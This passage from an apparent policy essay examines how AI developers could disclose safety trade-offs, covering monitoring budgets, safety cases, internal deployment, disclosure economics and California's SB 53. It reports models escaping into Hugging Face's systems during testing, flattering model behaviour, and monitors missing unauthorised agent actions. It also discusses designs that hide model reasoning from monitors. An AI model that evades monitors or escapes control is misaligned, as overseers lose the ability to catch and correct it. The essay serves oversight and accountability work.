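Publishing these choices also lets outside scientists challenge how companies balance safety and speed. Cotra points out that a catastrophic loss of control over AI would harm these scientists too, but they would gain far less from faster progress than company employees would. She expects standards written with their help to strike a very different balance. Outsiders also have biases. A researcher's reputation may depend on finding dangers, and anyone waiting for a new medicine has a stake in speed. Still, people with different biases looking at the same evidence are more likely to catch a bad estimate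 than colleagues who all hold shares in the company. Transformer suggests that outside experts might have caught the excessive flattery in a 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI's own tests missed.

Evaluators need scrutiny as well. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers cannot tell whether it investigated carefully or went easy on the company. Cotra wants evaluators to publish their evidence and methods, so that other scientists can judge their work and companies find it harder to get away with hiring lenient evaluators. She admits that this has limits. In its report on the Hugging Face incident, METR described its methods but kept its prompts and code private.

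Governments need information to write sensible rules. Ball and Kokotajlo disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, but they agree that democratic deliberation about AI is impossible if the public and many experts have no idea what companies are building. A badly informed public could pass harmful laws or fail to act when it should. Bommasani and colleagues add that governments also need information to decide which AI products to buy and where to send limited enforcement staff.

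On its own, the argument from regulation supports only confidential reports to a regulator. Ball and Kokotajlo want publication because they also fear that companies and a few senior officials could be the only people who know about a very powerful system. They consider such an imbalance of power incompatible with republican government. Bommasani and colleagues favour publication on more practical grounds, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm from a technology, especially when government resources are limited.

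Ball and Kokotajlo propose four measures, which could be laws or voluntary commitments. Companies would announce when a model first reaches a major new capability, without revealing how they achieved it. They would publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow. They would publish redacted safety cases for outsiders to comment on, but regulators would not have to approve them. Employees who report violations or extreme risks would have legal protection. None of these measures would require a company to disclose a safer option it rejected, although a safety case or a whistleblower might reveal one.

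### The AI 2040 plan for near-total openness

The AI 2040 project, which combines a scenario of AI's future with policy proposals, would go much further. Its Plan A rests on a deal between the United States and China to make AI development safe, in which each government can check that the other complies. As part of that deal, it recommends "total research transparency", which would let the public see nearly all research on frontier models almost immediately.

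Companies would keep a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and some training data in a database that no person could view. Everything else, including code and the models' chains of thought, would go into a second database, and anyone could request items from it. To stop thieves from smuggling out the weights, the plan would cap outgoing data at about one megabyte per second. People would bid for this capacity, and a free public database would keep a copy of whatever they took out. The public could also buy computing power in the same data centres to experiment on unfinished models.

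A company would struggle to hide a safety trade-off in such a system, because outsiders could read its experiments on the rejected option or run their own. The planners also expect companies to explore different options. Today, each company has a reason to research designs that make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, because a rival may do so first. If every rival saw the results at once, the company would take on extra risk without gaining a lead.

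The planners accept that total transparency has a serious drawback. By their very rough estimates, it would leak about 67% of progress in algorithms, compared with 47% if on-site auditors released redacted reports and 14% if researchers worked in isolation. The planners fear poor regulation more than secret AI projects, and they count on the deal to limit how much new progress there is to leak. Without a deal, the harm from leaks could easily outweigh the benefits of transparency, so the plan is a poor guide to what one company should publish on its own. The planners also expect the leading companies and large parts of the US executive branch to dislike the plan.

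### Trade secrets, security and the spread of risky techniques

Companies that spend billions of dollars on research don't want to hand the results to competitors. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) accepts that secrecy benefits society when publication would stop innovators from recovering their investment, but argues that publication is otherwise better because it spares others from repeating the work and lets them build on it.

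For safety trade-offs, this test roughly separates amounts from methods. A competitor learns almost nothing about how to build a better model from the fact that monitoring uses 20% as much computing power as the monitored models, but if it learns how an architecture cuts training costs, it can make the same saving. Bommasani and colleagues propose that companies publish what their competitors already know, and give more sensitive information to a government that can keep it secure.

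Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* quotes a person familiar with evaluators' past dealings with AI companies, who said that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with crucial intellectual property. This overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. A model's architecture is one example of such information.

Lawmakers can also make so many concessions to secrecy that little disclosure remains. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) follows a California bill on training data through the legislature. Critics objected that the bill was vague and technically unworkable and did too little to protect trade secrets. Legislators then added exemptions and let developers give general ranges instead of the more precise figures first required.

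In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, Pachocki released internal measurements of how well the company's models predict text. On his logarithmic scale, where lower is better, the figures fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for recent models. He conceded that the release would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi agreed that the disclosure put the company at a real disadvantage. But the figures were flattering, so they are weak evidence that OpenAI would be as open about a safer design it had rejected.

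Security is a better reason for withholding details than for withholding the whole decision. Bommasani and colleagues would publish general descriptions of risks but report a specific weakness first to the people who can fix it. They cite the lesson from computer security that hiding how a system works is a poor way to protect it. The comparison is imperfect because ordinary software can often be patched quickly, whereas Anthropic took about two months to refine Fable 5's biology filter. A newly discovered hole in a filter might take as long to close.

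Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured tiered disclosure, in which the public would get the broad findings and trusted technical bodies would get detailed scenarios and numbers. This arrangement suits safety trade-offs. A company could tell the public that it chose a monitor that misses more attacks than the alternative, and tell only a regulator which attacks those are.

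A harder problem arises when the dangerous information is a cheaper way to build a model. Suppose a developer rejects a design that would lower its costs but hide more of the model's reasoning. Outsiders need an estimate of the savings to judge whether the developer was right, but publishing that estimate gives other companies a reason to copy the design. After the reports about GPT-6 Astra's design, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson warned of a race to adopt such designs (Olson, in *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating a new security dilemma*).

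Secrecy offers limited protection because, as Olson notes, academics have spent years studying ways for AI systems to reason without human language, and news of Astra's design leaked before the release. The AI 2040 plan would remove the reward for racing by showing every result to every competitor, but this works only if all the serious competitors take part. A company that publishes alone gives away the technique, and its rivals can still gain by improving it in secret. Until others join in, the company would do better to publish how much reasoning its design hides and tell a regulator in confidence how much it saves.

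### Lawsuits, compelled speech and candour

A company that publishes the options it rejected may give future plaintiffs evidence against it. After an accident, a lawyer could quote its admission that a safer monitor existed and needed only 15% more computing power. Bommasani and colleagues reply that disclosure combined with outside checks could reduce a company's liability, because the company could show that it followed best practice. That should reassure companies that did so, but those that knowingly chose weaker protection, whose disclosures would teach the public the most, can expect disclosure to increase their liability.

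*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that workshop participants thought companies may have strong reasons to suppress useful information unless they have a safe harbour, a rule that shields those who report from some legal consequences. A safe harbour that only stopped plaintiffs from using the published document could let companies write more freely, but if it also excused the decision the document describes, victims could lose their remedy. Staying silent doesn't protect a company completely, since American courts can order it to hand over internal records.

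A law that forces companies to publish could also conflict with the US First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. According to Bommasani and colleagues, courts are more likely to uphold a requirement to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information than a "highly subjective" one, provided it isn't too burdensome. Many details of a safety trade-off are factual, such as how much computing power a monitor uses or how long a company delayed a release. Whether the remaining risk was acceptable is a matter of opinion, and a numerical estimate of that risk falls between fact and opinion. A law would probably be more likely to survive a legal challenge if it required companies to release estimates they already had than if it required them to judge their own conduct.

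Publication may also make internal debate less candid. Engineers who expect to see their rejected options in the press could stop writing them down, or stop looking for them. The AI 2040 planners similarly concede that if all research were public, companies might avoid studying their models' misbehaviour because they could not hide bad results. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* warns that publishing only safety cases would have "bad epistemic effects", meaning that people would reason worse about risk. One likely reason is that a safety case has to conclude that the system is safe enough, which tempts its writers to play down their doubts.

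Companies can avoid much of this by publishing the decision and keeping the debate private. They could pass the three-part test without releasing any meeting minutes. Some loss of candour probably remains, and it is hard to measure. OpenAI kept measuring monitorability and published an embarrassing decline, but it did so voluntarily, and its staff might behave differently if the law required it.

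### Could companies be more open at no cost?

Bommasani and colleagues think people often exaggerate the conflict between transparency and other values. They "strongly believe" that neither individual companies nor the industry has reached the Pareto frontier between transparency and values such as security, privacy, trade secrecy and innovation, so some gains in transparency would require little or no sacrifice of the others. They argue that companies already have much of the relevant information, and that very little of it would expose anyone's personal data. Governments could reduce the remaining work by providing good reporting systems and not asking for the same facts twice.

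They base this claim on how immature the industry's norms are and don't measure how far companies are from the frontier. The missing explanation for o3-pro and the missing percentage for the monitoring of customers support the claim, since publishing either wouldn't have helped competitors much. The claim is weaker for the savings from a risky architecture, because critics and imitators could use the same number.

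The California report rightly leaves embarrassment off its list of values, since the public has no interest in protecting a company from it. But companies care a great deal about avoiding embarrassment, so a disclosure can hurt the company that makes it without harming society. This helps explain why so many easy improvements remain undone.

Some critics fear "transparency washing", in which companies publish more but change nothing. Bommasani and colleagues respond that publication is more likely to lead to change when the media, researchers and civil society can all use the information, and when someone has a concrete plan for acting on it.

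### Why companies stay silent when candour should pay

Economic theory suggests that a safe developer shouldn't need a law or a moral argument to be open, because openness should earn it money. The reasoning comes from Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Grossman imagines a seller of closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller cannot lie but may be vague. If the seller promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller promises nothing, the buyer assumes the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

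When several firms sell similar products, the safest has a reason to disclose first, then the next safest, and so on. In an invented example, five developers sell similar AI subscriptions, each worth $100 a month before counting any harm. The expected harm per subscription is $0 for firm A, $20 for B, $40 for C, $60 for D and $80 for E. Each firm knows its own figure. Customers know the five figures but not which firm has which, and for now they bear all the harm themselves. If they knew each firm's figure, they would pay $100 for A's subscription, $80 for B's, $60 for C's, $40 for D's and $20 for E's. For a silent firm's subscription, they pay the average of these prices across all the firms that are still silent.

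| Firms still silent | Price a silent firm gets | Firms that gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | $60 | A (gets $100) and B (gets $80) |
| C, D, E | $40 | C (gets $60) |
| D, E | $30 | D (gets $40) |
| E | $20 | None |

Only E, the worst firm, has no reason to disclose, so buyers can identify it by its silence. They assume that a seller withholds information only when it is very unfavourable, an attitude Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". Grossman examined what a law that compels disclosure adds to a law against lying, and under these conditions it adds nothing.

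AI developers have not disclosed as the theory predicts. Fewer than a third of the companies approached for the 2025 transparency index agreed to report on themselves. Several of the theory's assumptions do not hold in this market.

The theory assumes that buyers can check claims. Grossman contrasts a count of oranges, which anyone can verify after the sale, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A developer's assurance that its safeguards are strong is more like the doctor's claim. If customers could not check the figures in the example, E could claim to cause no harm. Customers would then have no reason to believe A either, and every firm would be back at $60.

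Even exact numbers may not be comparable. When OpenAI published its perplexity figures, Kokotajlo thanked the company and said it had shared more than Anthropic. Such comparisons could start an unravelling by putting pressure on other developers to publish too. But as thezvi points out, scores vary with the test data and with how a model splits text into tokens. A competitor with a better model might struggle to prove it, so its silence is weak evidence that its model is worse.

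Grossman has a partial remedy for claims that buyers can't check. A car maker cannot easily prove that it builds cars well, but it can offer a warranty against breakdowns, which everyone can see. An AI developer could similarly promise to compensate customers whose data its agent deletes. It could not credibly promise to compensate the victims of a catastrophe, which might bankrupt it and would mostly hurt people who were never its customers.

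Buyers must also be able to tell when a seller is holding something back. Milgrom shows that a salesman with more data than the customer can absorb may report only the most favourable items. Someone who reads the summary of a long system card is in much the same position, although OpenAI did include Astra's reduced monitorability in its summary.

The seller may also have nothing to report. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) credits the economist Dye with showing in 1985 that sellers with bad news can stay silent when outsiders cannot tell whether a seller is hiding it or doesn't know. If customers in the example thought there was an even chance that a firm had never measured its harm, they would pay a silent firm about $51. A, B and C would still disclose their figures if they had them, but D and E would keep quiet and charge more than their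 subscriptions are worth. This doubt is realistic for AI, where a developer may release a model before it knows how long a safer version would take.

Disclosure also costs money, mainly because it helps rivals and may bring lawsuits and bad press. If it cost each firm $15 per subscription, D would get only $25 by disclosing but $30 by staying silent with E, so it would stay silent. If disclosure cost $25 per subscription, C would stay silent too.

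The assumption that matters most for AI safety is that customers bear the harm. Suppose they bear only a tenth of it and strangers bear the rest. Customers would then pay between $92 for E's subscription and $100 for A's, and $96 for one from a firm that discloses nothing. Even the safest firm would gain only $4 by disclosing, so if disclosure cost more than that, none of the five would disclose, even though E's subscription would still cause $80 of harm.

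CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) suggests that a company may also have reason to say nothing when it doesn't know what its audience wants. For example, if a developer reveals that it spends a fifth of a computing budget on monitoring, a cautious customer may be pleased, while an investor may see waste.

A government that buys AI products could restore some of the missing pressure to disclose, because it spends money on behalf of citizens who would bear much of the harm. If a developer didn't answer a question about safeguards, the government could assume the worst plausible answer, as Grossman's customers do about an unlabelled box. A developer with a good answer would then risk losing the contract by withholding it. The government would have to treat vague or uncheckable assurances as silence, or developers would offer those instead.

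## What would a useful disclosure contain, and when should it be made?

A buyer or regulator who wants to treat a vague answer as no answer must first decide what a good answer contains. Most of the disclosures that researchers and companies have proposed would reveal how large a danger is or how strong a safeguard is, but few would reveal the option the developer turned down.

### Testing with and without safeguards

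A safeguard's benefit is the difference between what a model does with and without it, so readers need test results for both. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) calls these tests post-mitigation and pre-mitigation evaluations. A pre-mitigation test measures what the model could help someone do without safeguards, which indicates how much harm could result if a user finds a jailbreak or a thief steals the model. A post-mitigation test measures whether the model refuses dangerous requests in practice, including from people who try to get around its safeguards.

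Either result can mislead by itself. A model may seem safe only because it knows too little to be dangerous, and the developer could then release a more knowledgeable successor with the same weak filter. A model that refuses every dangerous request in testing may still be very dangerous once someone gets past the filter.

In work published through the research organisation FAR.AI, Bowen and colleagues found that most companies reported tests with safeguards on or with safeguards off, but not both. OpenAI reported both for o1 but not yet for o3. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without defining the term, and gave no results with safeguards on. Google gave results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on. Meta offered one vague sentence about chemical, biological and nuclear risks from Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek reported no safety tests for R1. All these models are now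 old, and some companies have since done better. Anthropic's figures for jailbreaks with and without its filter are in the form the researchers wanted.

They also ran a small demonstration on four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' dangerous knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough to get past the filters. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70–75% correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. The researchers then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them, and each of the others with fewer than 15%. Thus o1 and GPT-4o looked equally worrying until the second test. The demonstration proves little about real danger, since making a weapon takes much more than answering chemistry questions and the researchers chose their risk thresholds arbitrarily.

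To disclose a trade-off, a company has to run the same tests on the safeguard it chose and the one it rejected, as Anthropic did with its four filter designs. Reporting both results for the chosen safeguard shows only what that safeguard achieves.

### Safety cases and risk reports

Test results need a document that explains what they mean. One such document is the safety case, which comes from industries where failures kill people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives the standard as "acceptably safe", so developers can disclose considerable remaining risk in a safety case as long as they argue that it is tolerable.

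Redwood Research would rather have companies publish risk reports than safety cases. A risk report would gather all the significant evidence about catastrophic risk at the company, including incidents, broken commitments, staff interviews and areas where the evidence is too weak to rule out a danger. Redwood doubts that companies will write adequate safety cases for the worst risks, and expects that a company that failed to do so would carry on anyway.

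Critics of this view reply that the burden of proof should fall on developers, because evidence about new models is sparse and a company can avoid looking for bad news. If the default document is a safety case, a lack of evidence means the company can't show its model is safe, which suggests it should stop. Readers of a risk report may instead take the same lack of evidence to mean that nobody has found a serious risk, and so that the company can go ahead.

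Redwood agrees about the burden of proof but doubts that a weak safety case would move anyone to act. It also thinks that staff who are arguing for safety are less likely to look for danger. As a compromise, it proposes that developers include a safety case in the risk report, where others can criticise it, and say so when they can no longer argue convincingly that a model is safe. This seems better than either document alone, because the evidence remains visible and the company still has to commit to a conclusion that later events can contradict.

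OpenAI moved in this direction on September 29, 2026, with guidelines for safety cases in reinforcement learning. In the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company calls such cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, but not internal or external deployment. Their recommendations include keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do and tracking how often models recognise that they are in a test.

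The guidelines also cover decision-making. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior leaders should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the training run. Those in charge of the run should answer for its safety in their performance reviews. The outline published by thezvi lists dissents, in the form of "pre-mortems" that imagine how the run could go wrong, along with remaining risks and later public disclosure. A document containing all this has much of the content of a risk report.

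In thezvi's view, even full compliance wouldn't amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count a model's attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. This would improve disclosure, because a company that reports only successful escapes can't show how often its safeguards stop misbehaviour. By November, OpenAI had begun using safety cases and had acknowledged that its new requirements slow its releases.

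A developer could still make a sound safety case that a monitor is good enough without mentioning that a month's delay would have allowed it to use a better one.

### What should companies say about internal models?

Much of the risk arises during internal deployment, before customers see a model. This period can easily fall outside a company's formal process. Under its May 2026 governance framework, for example, OpenAI assesses the risks of models it has released, but assesses internal ones only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight.

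*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes four categories of questions for developers to answer. The questions cover any model that does "privileged" work, meaning work that shapes the company's research or infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model.

| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Main benefit | Main risk |
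|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, and what share of internal computing they use | Outsiders can see how fast progress is and which dangers to expect | Rivals learn about research strategy and may speed up |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do, how long they work unsteered, and how many changes to training systems a human expert reviews | Outsiders can estimate how much damage an accident could do | Rivals learn working methods, and the company may face criticism |
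| Safety mitigations | Which monitors are in place, how the company has tried to defeat them, and how models score on tests for misbehaviour | Experts can judge the safeguards and find weaknesses | Attackers or a misbehaving model could use the details |
| Governance | Who has access, which uses are forbidden, and how the company responds to worrying behaviour | Outsiders can see who could misuse a model and how well the company has prepared | Companies may avoid examining themselves, or excuse weak rules by pointing to weaker ones elsewhere |

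For most of these risks, Charnock and colleagues suggest tiered disclosure. For example, a company could tell an assessor at once which family an internal model belongs to and tell the public after a short delay. Embarrassment is harder to avoid, because a confidential report keeps a bad practice out of the newspapers but still shows it to the regulator.

Companies already disclose parts of this list voluntarily. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* gives early data on how the company's staff use coding agents and how much these speed up research. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview before its staff began using it widely, and that it later said the model had made them about four times as productive on average. These two figures come close to describing a trade-off. Readers know how long Anthropic waited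 and roughly how much productivity it gave up by waiting, but they don't know what it might have found if it had tested for a week.

Since answering everything would be burdensome, Charnock and colleagues pick out four priorities: the behaviours a company monitors and how it plans to respond, the ways its internal models surpass its public ones, its safeguards, and the share of changes to its training systems that a human expert reviews. They chose these partly because companies could answer them without much sacrifice, and it shows. Attempts to defeat the safeguards are not on the short list, so a company could describe a monitor without revealing how often it fails. I̶n̶s̶t̶e̶a̶d̶

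### When should companies disclose?

Legislators could easily attach further duties to a model's release, since system cards already come out then, but the danger can begin months earlier. A duty that begins at release would not have applied in time to the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems, which were still being tested, or to GPT-6.1 Astra, which never reached customers.

A duty to disclose at release can also do harm. Companies race to release models, so they rush any work that delays a launch, and that work often falls to the safety researchers with the least time. The duty can also encourage the secrecy it was meant to reduce, because a company can postpone disclosure by keeping its best model for internal use. That model may then speed up the company's research while outsiders know nothing about it.

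In an invented example, a developer starts reinforcement learning on a new model on January 12. On February 9 the model passes a test that marks it as dangerous in cyberattacks. Staff start using it for their work on March 2, and customers get it on June 15.

| When the developer must disclose | Date of first disclosure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On public release | June 15, or never if it cancels the release | Misses training and internal use |
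| At the end of each quarter | March 31 | Can come weeks after a dangerous change |
| Within 15 days of crossing a capability threshold | February 24 at the latest | Depends on a test that detects the capability |
| Before reinforcement learning begins | January 12 at the latest | The developer doesn't yet know what the model will be able to do |

Fixed intervals are the easiest to enforce, because anyone can see whether a report is late. They also separate the paperwork from product launches. But they leave developers assessing each new model partly on evidence about an earlier one. That is reasonable while progress is gradual and safeguards have some margin. It was already hard to justify in September 2026, when OpenAI had a successor to GPT-6 Astra ready to consider for release less than a month after Astra itself.

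Capability thresholds tie disclosure to how dangerous a model is rather than to fixed dates. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains that if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and the company will delay if they aren't. A model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, for example, would need safeguards that stop customers from easily getting such help. Reaching the threshold could also require a report. But a developer that tests late or badly will cross the threshold without knowing it. OpenAI's first safety framework, from 2023, partly addressed this problem with a trigger that a company can't delay by failing to look for a capability. According to the forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework*, it called for dangerous-capability tests, with and without safeguards, at least every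 time effective training compute doubled.

Disclosure before training would come early enough to prevent harm, and OpenAI's guidelines call for a safety case at that point. Publishing the disclosure then would usually be a mistake, because rivals would learn about the model months before its release and much of the content would be guesswork. A confidential notice to a regulator, with publication later, avoids alerting rivals early and makes the guesswork less of a problem.

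Charnock and colleagues combine two of these approaches, calling for a report every 90 days or whenever a company significantly changes its use of internal models, whichever comes first. They cite one proposal for deciding what counts as significant, under which a company must update its report when a change undermines its last published safety case. Where little has changed, the company could mostly reaffirm the old report. Redwood would wait longer before requiring its full version, possibly until AI makes algorithmic progress about 1.5 times as fast, but it wants companies to start practising now. For safety trade-offs, the 90-day rule with a trigger for significant changes looks like the best of these options, as long as switching off or weakening a major safeguard always counts as significant.

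### Perplexity as a public measure of capability

A threshold also needs a measure that companies can share. Pachocki proposed using perplexity when he published OpenAI's scores on November 22, 2026.

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Perplexity measures how much probability it gave, on average, to the tokens that actually came next. If the model gave the first token probability p₁, the second p₂ and so on up to the last of N tokens, then

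log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is the number e raised to that power. Suppose a model gives four successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Its log-perplexity is about 1.04 and its perplexity about 2.8, so it is as uncertain as if it had to choose among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

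OpenAI measured its models' log-perplexity on its own internal code. It fell from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose from about 37% to 47%. That gain looks small for the difference between the first ChatGPT and a model that solves open problems. Nobody could have predicted the later model's mathematical ability from its log-perplexity. Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.68 and 0.70 and writes that he doesn't know what they will be.

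Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit that none of them will cross until they can monitor AI well enough, for example with a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI's chief executive and president backed the idea on November 30. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that they cited the competitive disadvantage of the company's September pause as a reason for common standards. But *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* (PYMNTS) notes that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date.

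Perplexity suits this purpose in one respect, because developers track it from early in training, well before they can test a finished model for dangerous skills. Its biggest weakness is that it leaves out everything a model gains later. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they were released almost three years apart and OpenAI made enormous progress in between by training models to reason. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress. No one knows the lowest possible score on a given text either, and Pachocki expects ever smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach it. Evenly spaced limits would therefore become looser as models get closer to that score, which is when the limits matter most.

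Outsiders can't check OpenAI's scores because they don't have the code it measured them on. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* found no equivalent figures from other developers. OpenAI has still revealed something about how fast its models are improving, but not what it gives up for safety. It would reveal that if it adopted a limit and then stopped at it, because everyone could see which model it had declined to build and for how long.

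### A specimen disclosure

The following invented disclosure is from Larkfield, a developer that is about to replace its coding agent L-3 with the more capable L-4. A monitor watches the agent for serious unauthorised actions, such as deleting a customer's data or breaking into another system. Larkfield doesn't yet have enough servers to run the monitor at full strength for every customer.

| Item | Entry | Who receives it |
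|---|---|---|
| Option taken | Release L-4 to all customers on March 2. Until March 30, run the monitor on half its planned budget, using 10% as much computing power as the agent instead of 20%. | Public |
| Main option refused | Wait for new servers and release L-4 on March 30 with full monitoring. | Public |
| Other option refused | Release L-4 on March 2 to half of customers, with full monitoring. Larkfield's contracts promise all business customers access on the same day. | Public |
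| Expected gain | Customers get L-4 four weeks earlier. | Public |
| Expected revenue | About $40 million extra (likely range $25 million to $55 million). | Regulator |
| Expected loss | In four weeks L-4 will attempt about 50 serious unauthorised actions (likely range 20 to 120), and the monitor will miss about 11 (4 to 26). If customers stayed with L-3, about 3 would get through (1 to 7). | Public |
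| Evidence | In a test with 400 planted cases, the monitor caught 360 on its full budget and 312 on half. Real cases may be harder to catch. | Public |
| Known weaknesses | The kinds of action that the monitor misses most often on half its budget. | Regulator |
| Records | The planted cases, the monitor's code and the calculations behind each estimate. | Assessor |
| Decision-maker | The chief executive, on February 20, with the support of the head of research. | Public |
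| Dissent | The head of safety objected that the estimate of 50 attempts comes from use by staff, and that customers will give L-4 access to more systems. | Public |
| Full objection | The head of safety's memo and the chief executive's reply. | Assessor |
| What would reverse the decision | Larkfield will recheck a random 10% of sessions with the full monitor. If it finds three or more serious actions that the weaker monitor missed, it will return all customers to L-3 within 24 hours. It will do the same if the servers haven't arrived by April 6. | Public |

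The regulator also receives everything marked for the public, and the assessor receives the whole document. Revenue is commercially sensitive, and a list of the monitor's blind spots would help an attacker. The records would be of little use to anyone without the time and access to work through them. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI's outside assessors can already see such material, including monitoring systems and evaluation data.

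An outsider can challenge the decision using only the public lines. Releasing L-4 to half of customers would have meant about 25 attempts. The full monitor missed 10% of planted cases, so it would have missed two or three of these attempts. L-3 would have added one or two from the other half. The total is about 4 missed attempts, compared with 3 for waiting and 11 for the option Larkfield chose. So most of the extra danger comes from a promise in Larkfield's contracts, which customers might well have agreed to change if asked.

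The promise to reverse the decision is weaker than it looks. On these estimates, the full monitor would catch about 6 of the 11 actions that the weaker one misses, so checking a tenth of the sessions should find fewer than one of those 6. Finding three would suggest about 30 in all, five times the forecast, and much of the damage would already have happened. A regulator could reasonably ask for a larger sample.

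Companies may most want to drop the line on dissent. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman) reported that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring during tests, months before the company's models escaped, and that executives ignored them to meet release deadlines. The public learned of this from leaked messages. If OpenAI had been required to record the objection and who overruled it, the executives would at least have had to write down a reason.

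Larkfield could instead have published this:

> We have optimised L-4's monitoring for efficiency while maintaining strong protections. In extensive testing, our monitor caught the large majority of serious misbehaviour. We will continue to strengthen our safeguards after launch.

Every sentence is defensible. Halving a budget is one way to be efficient, 312 out of 400 is a large majority, and the monitor will get stronger when the servers arrive. But readers wouldn't know that Larkfield had a safer monitor, that using it meant waiting four weeks, or that the head of safety had objected.

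A rule that required a number wouldn't fully solve this, because Larkfield could choose a flattering comparison. It could report that the weaker monitor will miss only 6 more actions than the full one would on the same release, 11 instead of 5. But the real alternative was to leave customers on L-3 for another month, and the early release will result in 8 more missed actions than that would have.

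## What do existing laws and commitments require?

Several laws now in force would have required a company like Larkfield to publish a safety policy and a summary of its test results, but none would have required it to publish the option it rejected. In the European Union, officials could also have read its reasons for going ahead. American lawmakers have focused on catastrophes, so their laws leave out many of the smaller risks that developers accept when they release a product early.

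### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed the year before, as a stricter version of the same law. SB 53, whose full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), relies heavily on documents that companies write for themselves.

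The law defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties and all of the fines apply to large developers. A start-up with little revenue that trained a model over the computing threshold would still have to publish a short report and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law sets no fine for breaking either rule.

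SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Larkfield expected its weaker monitor to miss about 11 serious unauthorised actions. SB 53 would not have required any disclosure about them unless one of them could plausibly have led to a disaster on this scale.

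A large developer must publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of internal use. The framework must also cover how the company reviews its safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The company must therefore describe its procedure for making safety trade-offs, but it doesn't have to reveal what it decided in a particular case or which other options it considered.

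SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the framework, but a company that violates its own framework breaks the law. Making voluntary promises enforceable is probably the law's most important effect, but it also gives lawyers a reason to keep those promises vague. A developer that promises to monitor every session can be fined for missing some, but is much less likely to be fined if it promises only "appropriate" monitoring.

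Under SB 53, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If the change weakened a safeguard, outsiders could compare the old rule with the new one, read the reason, and perhaps learn something about what the developer gained. This is the closest SB 53 comes to requiring developers to disclose a trade-off, but the requirement applies only to policy changes. Because its policy never mentioned the monitoring budget, Larkfield could have halved that budget for a month without having to disclose it under this rule.

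The law also requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a model. Every frontier developer must list basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under their framework. A system card can serve as the report. A developer can therefore no longer wait nearly three months after releasing a model above the threshold to publish this material, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o card.

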